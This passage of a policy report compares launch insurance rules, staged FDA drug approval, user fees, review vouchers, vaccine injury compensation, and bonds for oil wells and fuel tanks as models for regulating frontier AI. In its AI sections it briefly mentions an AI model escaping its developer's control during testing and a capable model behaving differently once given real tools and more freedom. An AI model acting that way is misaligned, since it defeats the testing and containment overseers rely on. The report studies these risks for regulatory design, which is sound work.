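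The FAA has 180 days to decide on a launch license application, but it can pause this period while it waits for missing information, and talks before the application don't count. Some companies say these talks last for years. The FAA said in 2024 that it took an average of 151 days to issue a license. One license can cover many launches from several sites. If the holder breaks the license's terms, the FAA can suspend or revoke the license, or fine the holder up to $100,000 for each day of a violation. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches.

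Congress added the financial condition in 1988, partly because treaties make the United States liable when an American launch damages another country. The current federal regulations, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, require a licensee to show that the money is available before beginning a launch.

The amount of insurance a launch operator needs depends on the maximum probable loss, the largest loss that the FAA thinks likely enough to insure against. The FAA counts losses with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, and at least 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property. The operator insures up to these amounts, but never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for the public or $100 million for government property. The requirement is lower if the FAA decides that the world insurance market does not offer that much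 at a reasonable cost. Instead of buying insurance, an operator can prove in some other way that it can pay.

The policy must cover the launch company, its customers, its contractors and the government, and it must pay from the first dollar of loss. The insurer cannot cancel the whole policy over a missed premium. If one party breaks the policy's terms, the insurer may refuse to cover that party but must still cover the others. These conditions make victims more likely to be paid, but they limit the insurer's ability to refuse payment to customers who break the terms, which Trout lists as a tool against moral hazard.

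The law allows the government to pay up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, in claims above the required insurance. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, puts the current figure at about $3.4 billion, but the rise in consumer prices since 1989 suggests something closer to $4 billion. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* explains that Congress must first provide the money and that the government does not cover willful misconduct by the license holder. This coverage applies only to licenses whose applications are complete by September 30, 2028, a deadline Congress has extended many times.

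### One launch worked through

Suppose a company wants to put a satellite into orbit from a coastal site. The FAA models how the rocket might fail, where the debris would fall and who might be there. Its current method follows insurers' catastrophe models, which simulate tens of thousands of scenarios to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are. The FAA then values each casualty at $3 million. The probabilities below are invented, and the government layer is rounded to $4 billion.

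| Loss to the public | Chance per launch of a loss this large or larger | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress agrees | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million (3 casualties) | 1 in 1 million | $9 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $90 million (30 casualties) | 1 in 10 million | $90 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $900 million (300 casualties) | 1 in 100 million | $90 million | $810 million | Nothing |
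| $4.8 billion (1,600 casualties) | 1 in 1 billion | $90 million | $4 billion | About $710 million |

The maximum probable loss is $90 million, because that is the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. The company buys a $90 million policy and sends proof to the FAA at least 30 days before the licensed activity begins. Cover starts with that activity and lasts until at least 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket. If the FAA receives new information before then, it can recalculate the loss and change the requirement. The FAA stresses in *Financial Responsibility* that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss, as the lower rows of the table show.

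A figure of $90 million is realistic, since an industry committee reported in FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) that the requirement is often around $100 million. The committee cites an FAA estimate that casualties account for about 80% of the requirement for harm to the public during flight, so the total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each casualty. The FAA has used $3 million since 1986. Adjusted for consumer prices, that would now be about $9 million, and the company in the example would have to insure $270 million. The committee wants to keep the $3 million figure and says that $300 million to $400 million of cover would probably be unachievable across the industry.

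In 1996, the FAA thought the chance that a launch from a federal site would injure a member of the public was at most about 1 in 1 million. It expected that a threshold of 1 in 1 million would make the maximum probable loss zero, and companies would not have needed insurance. It did not believe Congress had intended that, so it chose a threshold of 1 in 10 million, which was low enough to produce a requirement.

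The committee wants to change the threshold to 1 in 1 million. The FAA now says this is unlikely to reduce the requirement to almost nothing. In the example, the required cover would fall from $90 million to $9 million, and the government might have to pay up to $81 million more after an accident. But because the chance of a loss above $9 million is 1 in 1 million, the change would cost the government at most $81 per launch on average. If the FAA's model understates the risk a thousandfold, that average could reach $81,000.

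The committee also cites the lack of injuries to uninvolved members of the public in about 1,000 American launches since 1986. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about events this rare. Even if one launch in 500 injured a bystander, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no such injuries in 1,000 launches.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the model. The committee complained that the FAA refused it full access to reports on the software behind the calculations. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA had not fully carried out a congressionally ordered evaluation of its method.

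If the probabilities are roughly right, the company has little reason to build a safer rocket to lower its premium, because the insurer already expects to pay little. The company can still reduce the cover it must buy by choosing a remote site or a route away from towns, which puts fewer people at risk. The FAA committee asked for a breakdown of each calculation of required cover partly so that operators could make such choices earlier. The rocket itself is made safer mainly through the safety review.

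### How fast the launch rules change

The FAA consolidated its launch rules under one regulation, Part 450, which generally sets safety targets and lets companies propose how to meet them. Smith (2026), in *FAA Moves to Single Licensing Framework for Commercial Space Launches*, reports that the agency issued 14 licenses under that rule between 2021 and March 2026. Companies complain of delays, which FAA officials blame on incomplete applications and unfamiliarity with the new system.

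Changes to existing licenses take up much of the FAA's time. Over five years, the agency received 17 new applications and 179 requests for modifications, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Six modifications to one license took 10,747 staff hours in a year, or nearly 1,800 hours each, close to a year's work for one person. Thirteen modifications to another averaged about 530 hours.

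The government now wants many more launches. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) reports that officials expect 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. In October 2026, the FAA proposed five rules that would mostly simplify safety analyses and applications. It has since proposed three more and plans a broader overhaul in 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) describes another proposal, which would waive requirements under 13 laws, most of them environmental.

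More launches also increase the government's total exposure, even if each rocket is as safe as before, because the FAA sets the insurance threshold for each launch separately. If the chance of a loss above the insured amount is 1 in 10 million per launch, such a loss would happen about once every 50,000 years at 200 launches a year, and about once every thousand years at 10,000 launches a year.

### The moratorium on passenger-safety rules

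Congress has taken a much lighter approach to the safety of people who pay to fly into space. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, regulators may restrict a design feature or operating practice to protect people on board only after it has contributed to a serious injury, a death or a dangerous near miss on a commercial human spaceflight. This limit lasts until January 1, 2028, and does not affect rules that protect the public on the ground.

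Congress relies on informed consent instead of safety rules. The operator must tell passengers in writing about the risks, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Passengers must then agree in writing to fly.

Congress deliberately put innovation first when it adopted the moratorium. There were few flights to learn from, so early rules might have locked in poor designs, which Anderljung and colleagues also feared in AI. But under the moratorium, regulators can't act until someone is hurt or nearly hurt. Congress first set it to expire in 2012 and has extended it eight times, sometimes for only a few months. PolicyRisk reports that the industry is lobbying to make it permanent.

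The case for waiting to regulate is stronger for space passengers than for frontier AI. Passengers choose to fly and know the danger, so Shavell's argument about informed customers applies to them. Victims of a cyberattack or engineered disease would not have agreed to the risk. A closer equivalent for AI would leave developers free to experiment where only informed users could be hurt, and regulate dangers to everyone else from the start.

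### A maximum probable loss for an AI model

Before calculating a maximum probable loss for an AI model, a regulator would need a list of ways the model could cause serious harm. For a rocket, engineers can combine possible failures with the flight path, the debris and a population map. For an AI model, the list might include theft of the model, its use in a cyberattack or in designing a biological weapon, and its escape from the developer's control during testing. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risk can seem unclear, but argue that recent inventories of risks make it easier to adapt methods from nuclear safety. A regulator can use an inventory to avoid overlooking known dangers, but not to show that the list is complete.

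Probabilities are even harder to estimate. A rocket's failures come from physics and human error, and engineers can test its parts, but much of the danger from AI depends on people who will change their plans when a developer adds a safeguard. A regulator would also have to decide what period the probability covers, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year comes to about 1% over ten years. A launch lasts minutes, and its insurance can end a month or so later, but a model may be in use for years, and stolen or freely released copies may last much longer.

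The FAA's threshold would also produce very large loss estimates. For the invented AI firm, with its 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the maximum probable loss would be at least $100 billion, and probably more, since worse disasters might also be likely enough to meet the threshold. If lawmakers then copied the $500 million ceiling, the required cover would be far too small to make the firm take its precaution. For the riskiest models, the ceiling would set the amount of insurance regardless of the estimated loss.

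A regulator could still use the estimate to refuse a license if the expected harm was too large, to set a fee, or to decide how large a public backstop should be. A higher threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, would require less guessing about extremely rare events, but the government or the victims would bear the losses from rarer disasters.

The damage estimate would need a wider definition of loss than the one in launch rules, which count only bodily injury and damage to tangible property. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a week might cost billions of dollars in lost business without damaging any equipment, so its maximum probable loss under those rules could be close to zero. Lawmakers could set standard values for a death, a day without electricity or a stolen medical record, as the FAA does for a casualty. Standard values make calculations quicker and easier to compare, but the old $3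 million figure shows that they need regular updates.

Finally, the regulator would need a rule for recalculating the loss when the model changes. The eCFR requires launch applicants to promptly report changes to the information they supplied. Developers update AI models much more often than companies redesign rockets. If each update took 1,800 staff hours to review, weekly updates from one developer would occupy about 50 officials. The law could instead list the changes that trigger a full review, such as a large amount of extra training, access to new tools, weaker safeguards, or test results that reveal a dangerous ability. Small updates could require only a notice to the regulator.

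Such a list would need to cover changes that seem minor, as the expansion of MCAS might have. Giving an AI model permission to run programs on other computers might take one line of code, yet it could allow accidents that were impossible when the regulator made its first estimate. The regulator would therefore need access to the developer's records and test results, because a developer that has misjudged a change may not think it worth reporting.

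## Staged approval, fees and vouchers for medicines

Engineers can predict much of the danger of a rocket launch from the rocket's design and flight path, but a new drug's effects on patients are much harder to predict from its chemistry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, therefore makes companies test new drugs first on animals and then on people, and widens its permission as the results come in. It does not require drug makers to insure their products, but the system does use fees to pay for reviews, vouchers to reward certain research, and a tax to compensate people with vaccine injuries.

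### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier AI models before release, recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. A company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the FDA's review period to 180 days and required evidence that a drug works. Since then, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

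| Stage | What the company does | How it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | Tests the drug on cells and animals | It applies to begin human trials, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects |
| Phase 1 | Gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose | Side effects are acceptable |
| Phase 2 | Treats up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work | Results justify a larger trial |
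| Phase 3 | Compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients | It applies for approval with all its results |
| Review | Answers the FDA's questions and opens its records and factories to inspectors | The FDA approves the drug for a stated use |
| After sale | Reports side effects and runs any further studies the FDA requires | The FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval |

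About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and many of the others fail before thousands of people have taken them. The FDA can halt a trial that looks too dangerous.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. If its trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if the FDA hasn't shown that it is harmful. The company has to look for side effects even if it would rather not know about them. The weakness is that the company runs the trials and reports the results, so the FDA needs inspectors who can check the data.

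Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of producing at least one case. Monitoring after sale therefore matters, although *Certified Safe* notes that companies carry out almost all drug recalls voluntarily, because selling a dangerous drug could ruin their reputation and finances.

### Fees and review deadlines

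Congress first allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviews in 1992. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 costs $4,600,753 if it needs clinical data and half as much if it doesn't. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, with a limit of five such fees per application. The FDA can waive fees for a small company's first application, and it charges no application fee for most rare-disease drug applications.

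In return, the FDA accepts deadlines. It aims to decide 90% of priority applications within six months, while a standard review ordinarily takes ten. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts when the FDA accepts the application for review, about two months after it arrives. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, next in 2027, and the agency would find them harder to defend if it were often late.

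RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue from prescription drug fees at about $1.52 billion this year, before adjustments. The FDA sets its rates to reach a revenue target, so approving one more drug brings it little extra money. It also collects the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. These rules make an agency funded by industry less likely to approve drugs for the revenue, though industry still has influence when Congress renews the program.

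Like other flat fees, the application fee doesn't make companies more careful. An AI regulator could also fund itself through application fees, but it would depend on far fewer companies. If five developers paid equal shares of its budget, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income if one stopped applying. An annual charge on every license holder would provide steadier income than a fee for each model.

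### Vouchers for faster review

A priority review voucher entitles its holder to have a drug reviewed in six months instead of the standard ten, under the same standard of evidence. Congress created vouchers in 2007 for companies that win approval for drugs against tropical diseases. It later added drugs for rare childhood diseases and, for a time, medical products that counter biological and other threats. The company can use its voucher for another drug or sell it, and the buyer can resell it.

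The user of a voucher also pays a special fee, which was $1,962,472 in fiscal 2026. The FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains how the agency calculated it. In fiscal 2024 it spent $290.4 million on 76 comparable applications, 42 of them with priority. It has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumed that squeezing ten months of work into six costs 1.67 times as much. If a is the cost of a standard review, then

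42 × 1.67a + 34a = $290.4 million

A standard review therefore costs about $2.8 million and a priority review about $4.7 million. The fee is the difference between the two, adjusted for rising costs.

Companies pay far more than that for the voucher itself. BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* called that price, disclosed in January 2026, the highest in almost a decade. In October, Ultragenyx (2026) announced the sale of a voucher for $210 million, and a week later it sold a second for $203 million. At $200 million, the buyer pays about $1.6 million for each day of the four months saved. A company will pay this if it expects large sales of its drug and wants to start selling sooner, while its patents still keep competitors out.

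The voucher program for childhood diseases lapsed in late 2024, and a law signed on February 3, 2026 restored it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reports that a voucher sold for $180 million in April, even though Congress had extended the program through at least 2029, which should lower prices by increasing the supply of vouchers.

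It is harder to tell how much research the vouchers cause. Ultragenyx says that money from an earlier voucher helped pay for both of the drugs that earned its latest two, but the company has a financial reason to praise the program. RAPS describes a study by Liu and colleagues of 36 drugs that earned childhood-disease vouchers between 2017 and 2023. Their median price was $788,705 a year. Worldwide revenue averaged $363 million in the first year for the 26 drugs with available figures, and $850 million in the third year for the 19 with available figures. Some of these drugs would probably have been worth developing without a voucher. Still, a few big sellers can pull up an average, and investors had to commit money before knowing which drugs would succeed.

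Part of the reward can also go to someone other than the company that wins approval. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher for $190 million, but former owners of a business connected with the drug are entitled to about half the net proceeds. This split may be reasonable if the former owners did the early work.

The FDA has had more trouble with a separate scheme that it created itself, the commissioner's priority vouchers. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that the agency suspended the scheme in November after experts questioned how it chose the winners. The statutory vouchers are less open to this complaint because Congress set the main condition in advance, which is that the company must win approval for a drug against a qualifying disease.

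Lawmakers could offer AI developers a similar reward for safety research that customers won't pay for, such as a method of detecting hidden dangerous abilities. They would first need a test of success as clear as drug approval, and they would have to decide which reviews a voucher could speed up. A voucher is valuable only if the ordinary review is slow, and using one on the most dangerous models would rush the reviews that need the most care. Limiting priority to low-risk models, or discounting fees instead, would be safer, although the reward might then be worth much less.

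### The vaccine injury fund

Congress created a no-fault compensation program for vaccine injuries in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* lists its aims as stabilizing that market, preserving public confidence and paying families with less conflict than a lawsuit. People who claim an injury must generally apply to the program before suing the manufacturer.

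A tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease prevented finances the fund, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The program pays for medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable legal fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that administers it. The death benefit is also $250,000. Those limits date from the 1980s and would be roughly three times as high if they had kept up with consumer prices. PolicyRisk reports that a House bill from July 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 per dose.

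Victims do not depend on one manufacturer's solvency. But the tax is another flat charge, so the program relies on the FDA to keep bad vaccines off the market.

A charge on AI subscriptions or computing power could build a similar fund, but it would suit frequent, modest injuries better than a catastrophe. After more than three decades of collecting, the vaccine fund held about $4.6 billion in investments in September 2024, according to *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), a Treasury report. That is less than 5% of the cost of the $100 billion accident in the earlier examples. AI also has no equivalent of the official table of recognized vaccine injuries and the time in which each should appear, which spares many victims from having to prove the cause from scratch.

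### The evidence on caution and delay

A regulator can approve a product that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or reject one that would have helped (a Type II error). Delaying a good drug resembles the second error, since patients go without it in the meantime.

Officials have more reason to fear the first mistake. Journalists can find and name the victims of a bad drug, but people who die for lack of an unapproved one seldom know that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a libertarian opinion piece, calls them an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is far too cautious as a result. The incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the harm is.

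The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used market conditions before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterward, well below his prediction. He also looked at how demand for new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them, and found little sign that the law had improved the screening of ineffective ones. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

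Critics doubted both parts of this calculation. Drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation reduced innovation but much of the decline had other causes. Peltzman's second test assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. But when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about 1,050 ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of these for years.

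User fees let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster, so they provide a test of the effects of quicker approval. The GAO reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be due to chance.

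Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The larger figures were converted from estimated economic gains, so they are less direct than a count of patients saved. The comparison favors speed, but the fees also paid for extra staff, and a deadline without more reviewers could have worse results.

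Deadlines may themselves make approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Because there were so few withdrawals, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed the data. The result is a reason to monitor approvals made near a deadline, but it is not a reliable measure of the harm.

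### An error threshold for each disease

Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that the limit should depend on the disease. They choose the size of the trial and the passing threshold that together minimize expected harm to patients:

½ · c₁ · (αN + n) + ½ · c₂ · N · (β + γn)

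Here α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one. N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The harm per patient is c₁ from an ineffective drug's side effects and c₂ from the disease without the new drug. The halves come from assuming that the drug is equally likely to work or not. The term γn accounts for delay. A larger trial takes longer, so each additional patient per group removes 0.004% of the benefit that an effective drug would bring.

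The paper derives c₁ and c₂ from American data on death and disability, on a scale where 1 means death. Side effects score 0.07 for every disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, but prostate cancer only 0.05, since far fewer of its patients die. The best threshold is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

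The formula can also show how much is lost by using a single threshold for every disease. The table compares the best design in the 2015 paper with the best trial size under a fixed 2.5% threshold, using the paper's assumptions.

| Disease and threshold | Patients per group | Chance of rejecting an effective drug | Expected harm per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, 27.9% | 1,027 | 1.2% | 303 |
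| Pancreatic cancer, 2.5% | About 2,100 | 1.8% | 404 |
| Prostate cancer, 1.2% | 2,414 | 1.8% | 33 |
| Prostate cancer, 2.5% | About 2,100 | 1.8% | 35 |

The fixed rule barely changes the expected harm for prostate cancer but raises it by a third for pancreatic cancer, mostly because of delay. The looser threshold allows a trial half the size, and for pancreatic cancer patients the benefit of the time saved outweighs the harm from additional bad approvals.

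These results depend heavily on the inputs. Assuming a 50% chance that the drug works is optimistic for some diseases, and a drug with worse side effects than average would need a stricter threshold. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would waste on useless drugs. But unlike a uniform 2.5% rule, it requires a regulator to state how bad each mistake would be.

A regulator would have to change the formula before using it for frontier AI. In the drug model, the same group of patients bears the harm from either mistake, and both harms grow with the number of patients. A dangerous AI model could injure millions of people who never use it, even if it has few customers. Delaying an AI model could still be harmful if it would speed up medical research, and economic models of delay are meant to estimate that loss. The threshold could be looser where only informed users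 are at risk, as with the rules for space passengers.

### Approval regulation for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a government license depends at least partly on required experiments. They think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to assign reliable probabilities to, risks can spread beyond the user, and many separate parties help to build and deploy a model. They expect that better testing, and experience with other forms of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems.

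A cancer trial might measure one-year survival in adults with one type of tumor who take a fixed dose of a drug. The FDA can then approve the drug for that use. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but the drug itself doesn't change. A general-purpose AI model has no single dose or outcome to measure. Its behavior depends on the user's instructions, the tools it can operate and any later training, so the regulator would have to decide which combination it was approving.

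*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write a list of requirements for each model and that the developer plan experiments to meet each one. The main difficulty, for which it cites Carpenter and Ezell, is making the list complete when the risks are new. Running many tests doesn't solve this. If a million randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answer, the failure rate on such requests is probably below 3 in a million. But attackers don't choose requests at random, and one who finds a request that works can share it with thousands of others.

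The timing of approval also differs. An untested drug in a locked laboratory endangers almost nobody, so the FDA can wait until a company wants to try it on people. A newly trained AI model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring one approval before training, based on security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities, and another before release. A developer might still use the model secretly or report false results, so the regulator would need to monitor computing as well as read applications.

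Gradually increasing exposure is the part of drug regulation that transfers best to AI. A developer could first test a model on isolated computers, then let a small group of employees use it, then open it to outside testers and finally to the public. Each step would need evidence from the one before. The comparison with trial phases is imperfect, because a capable model might behave differently once it has real tools and more freedom, and a single serious failure in an early phase could affect people outside the test. The first stage would therefore need tighter containment than a phase 1 trial.

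The regulator could also approve a model only for certain uses or customers, as the FDA does when it approves a drug for one disease. This could work while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can block other uses. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would permanently end that control. A staged license would therefore have to treat publication as a separate, final step and require stronger evidence for it than for a release through the developer's own service.

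## Measured effects of bonds and insurance on oil wells and fuel tanks

The rules for reactors, rockets and medicines don't show clearly how much a financial requirement changes a company's behavior. Nuclear and launch accidents are too rare to measure an effect, and safety inspections may also have influenced companies. Oil wells and gas stations offer better evidence because there are thousands of them, they pollute soil and water every year, and some states changed the financial rules on a known date.

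### The Texas bond requirement

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless the operator plugs it with cement. Plugging is an expense with no return, so a company that is about to close may walk away and leave the state to pay. Fines do little to stop this. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) cites a review which found that Texas collected only a third of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas companies in 2001 and 2002. When a penalty went uncollected, the most common reason was that the company had closed and had no assets.

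Texas first required bonds in 1991, but a company with a clean four-year record could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead, and most did. A 2001 law extended the requirement to every producer. Almost all producers that posted bonds bought surety bonds or similar guarantees from an insurer or bank instead of depositing their own money.

An operator with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged a safe, solvent company 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but a company with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 15% and might have to put up collateral. The bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year, so the higher premium would have been about a seventh of their revenue or more.

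The published study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), compares similar Texas companies that came under the rule at different times, which helps to separate the rule's effect from changes in the oil price. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so companies could not choose their date.

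About 5% to 7% of producers left the industry because of the requirement, on top of the roughly 10% who would have left that year anyway. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives annual exit rates for companies that were already producing before 1997:

| Size of producer | Left in the year before | Left during the rollout | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
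| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low rates in the last column suggest that some of the companies that left during the rollout would have closed soon anyway, although rising oil prices also helped the survivors. The companies that left tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. Many of their wells kept producing under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 12.8% of high-quality leases changed hands during the rollout, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5%, while output from the largest producers did not change.

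### Fewer abandoned wells and violations

Companies leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 wells a month before the bond requirement and about 3 a month afterward. The drop began only in March 2003 because most companies that left during the rollout had never bought a bond. It probably came partly from the worst operators leaving and partly from the remaining ones behaving better, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

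Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that this drop came from small producers, with no meaningful change among large ones. This pattern fits the judgment-proof problem, since large companies could already pay for the damage they caused.

Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, but this result is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so he compared statewide totals before and after the law passed in June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply. Producers may have started to clean up early to get a cheaper bond, but something else may also have changed in Texas that summer. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a drop of 51%, with a margin of error from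 about 5% to nearly 100%. The Louisiana comparison gives stronger support to the findings on exits and abandoned wells than to this one.

### Michigan's switch to private insurance

The Texas study compares companies before and after they needed a bond. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares two groups that both had coverage, one at a flat charge and the other at a risk-based price.

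In 1988, the federal government required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy private insurance with at least $1 million of coverage per leak or join a state fund. Private coverage was scarce and expensive, and station owners warned that many stations would close. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana therefore set up funds, financed mostly by a tax on gasoline. Owners in such funds typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new fiberglass or rusting steel.

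By the mid-1990s, claims had exhausted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Over the next eight years, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

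A premium schedule from one insurer in 2004 helps explain why. For $1 million of cover, it charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner replacing a tank would pay up to $3,000 more for a double-walled model than for a single-walled one, but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money. That is a net gain of at least $2,300. Under a state fund, the better tank would save the owner nothing on cover. Private insurance also gave owners a reason to replace old tanks sooner, and some insurers refused to cover the worst ones.

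The funds were also lenient with owners who broke the technical rules. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the researchers that states did not always withhold payment when they could, because doing so could leave the pollution in the ground. A private insurer doesn't have the same public duty, and it can cancel the policy of an owner who hides an earlier leak.

Where a state fund existed, nearly every owner used it because it was so cheap, so the result does not come from careful owners choosing private insurance. Michigan's tanks were also slightly older than those in neighboring states, which should have made its leaks worse. A more serious worry is that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down. The researchers doubt this because officials test the soil when an owner removes a tank, buyers test it before they purchase a station, and the penalty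 for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day.

Still, only one of the three states made the switch, so another change in Michigan could account for part of the drop. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) provides some support from elsewhere. It found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, though it used statewide totals instead of records for each station.

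Despite its record, the flat-rate system proved hard to abandon, and more than 30 states still ran such funds in 2011. Lawmakers had created them because tank owners were required to have coverage before an insurance market existed. The same could happen with AI if insurers declined to cover frontier developers at first. A government fund might then fill the gap at a flat charge, and developers would have good reason to defend it.

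### Bonds that no longer cover the cleanup

Texas's bonds changed the behavior of small producers even though they were far too small to pay for plugging the producers' wells. When the state extended the bond requirement in 2001, it kept the 1991 amounts. McFarland, a lawyer who writes about oil and gas, noted during a later state review that legislators still had not revised the amounts. Consumer prices have more than doubled since 1991.

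The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported a state estimate of $303 million to clean up 6,000 abandoned Texas wells, or about $50,000 each. At that price, the $25,000 bond that covers ten wells would pay for about half the cleanup of one well. Bonds covered about a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and that legislators had passed a bill requiring companies to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years.

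The federal government was slower still, keeping the minimum bond for drilling on federal land at $10,000 per lease from 1960 until 2024. Keeping pace with inflation would have raised it to more than $100,000. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a 2019 estimate that bonds provided an average of $2,122 per federal well. That would pay for about 6% of a cleanup even if it cost only $35,000.

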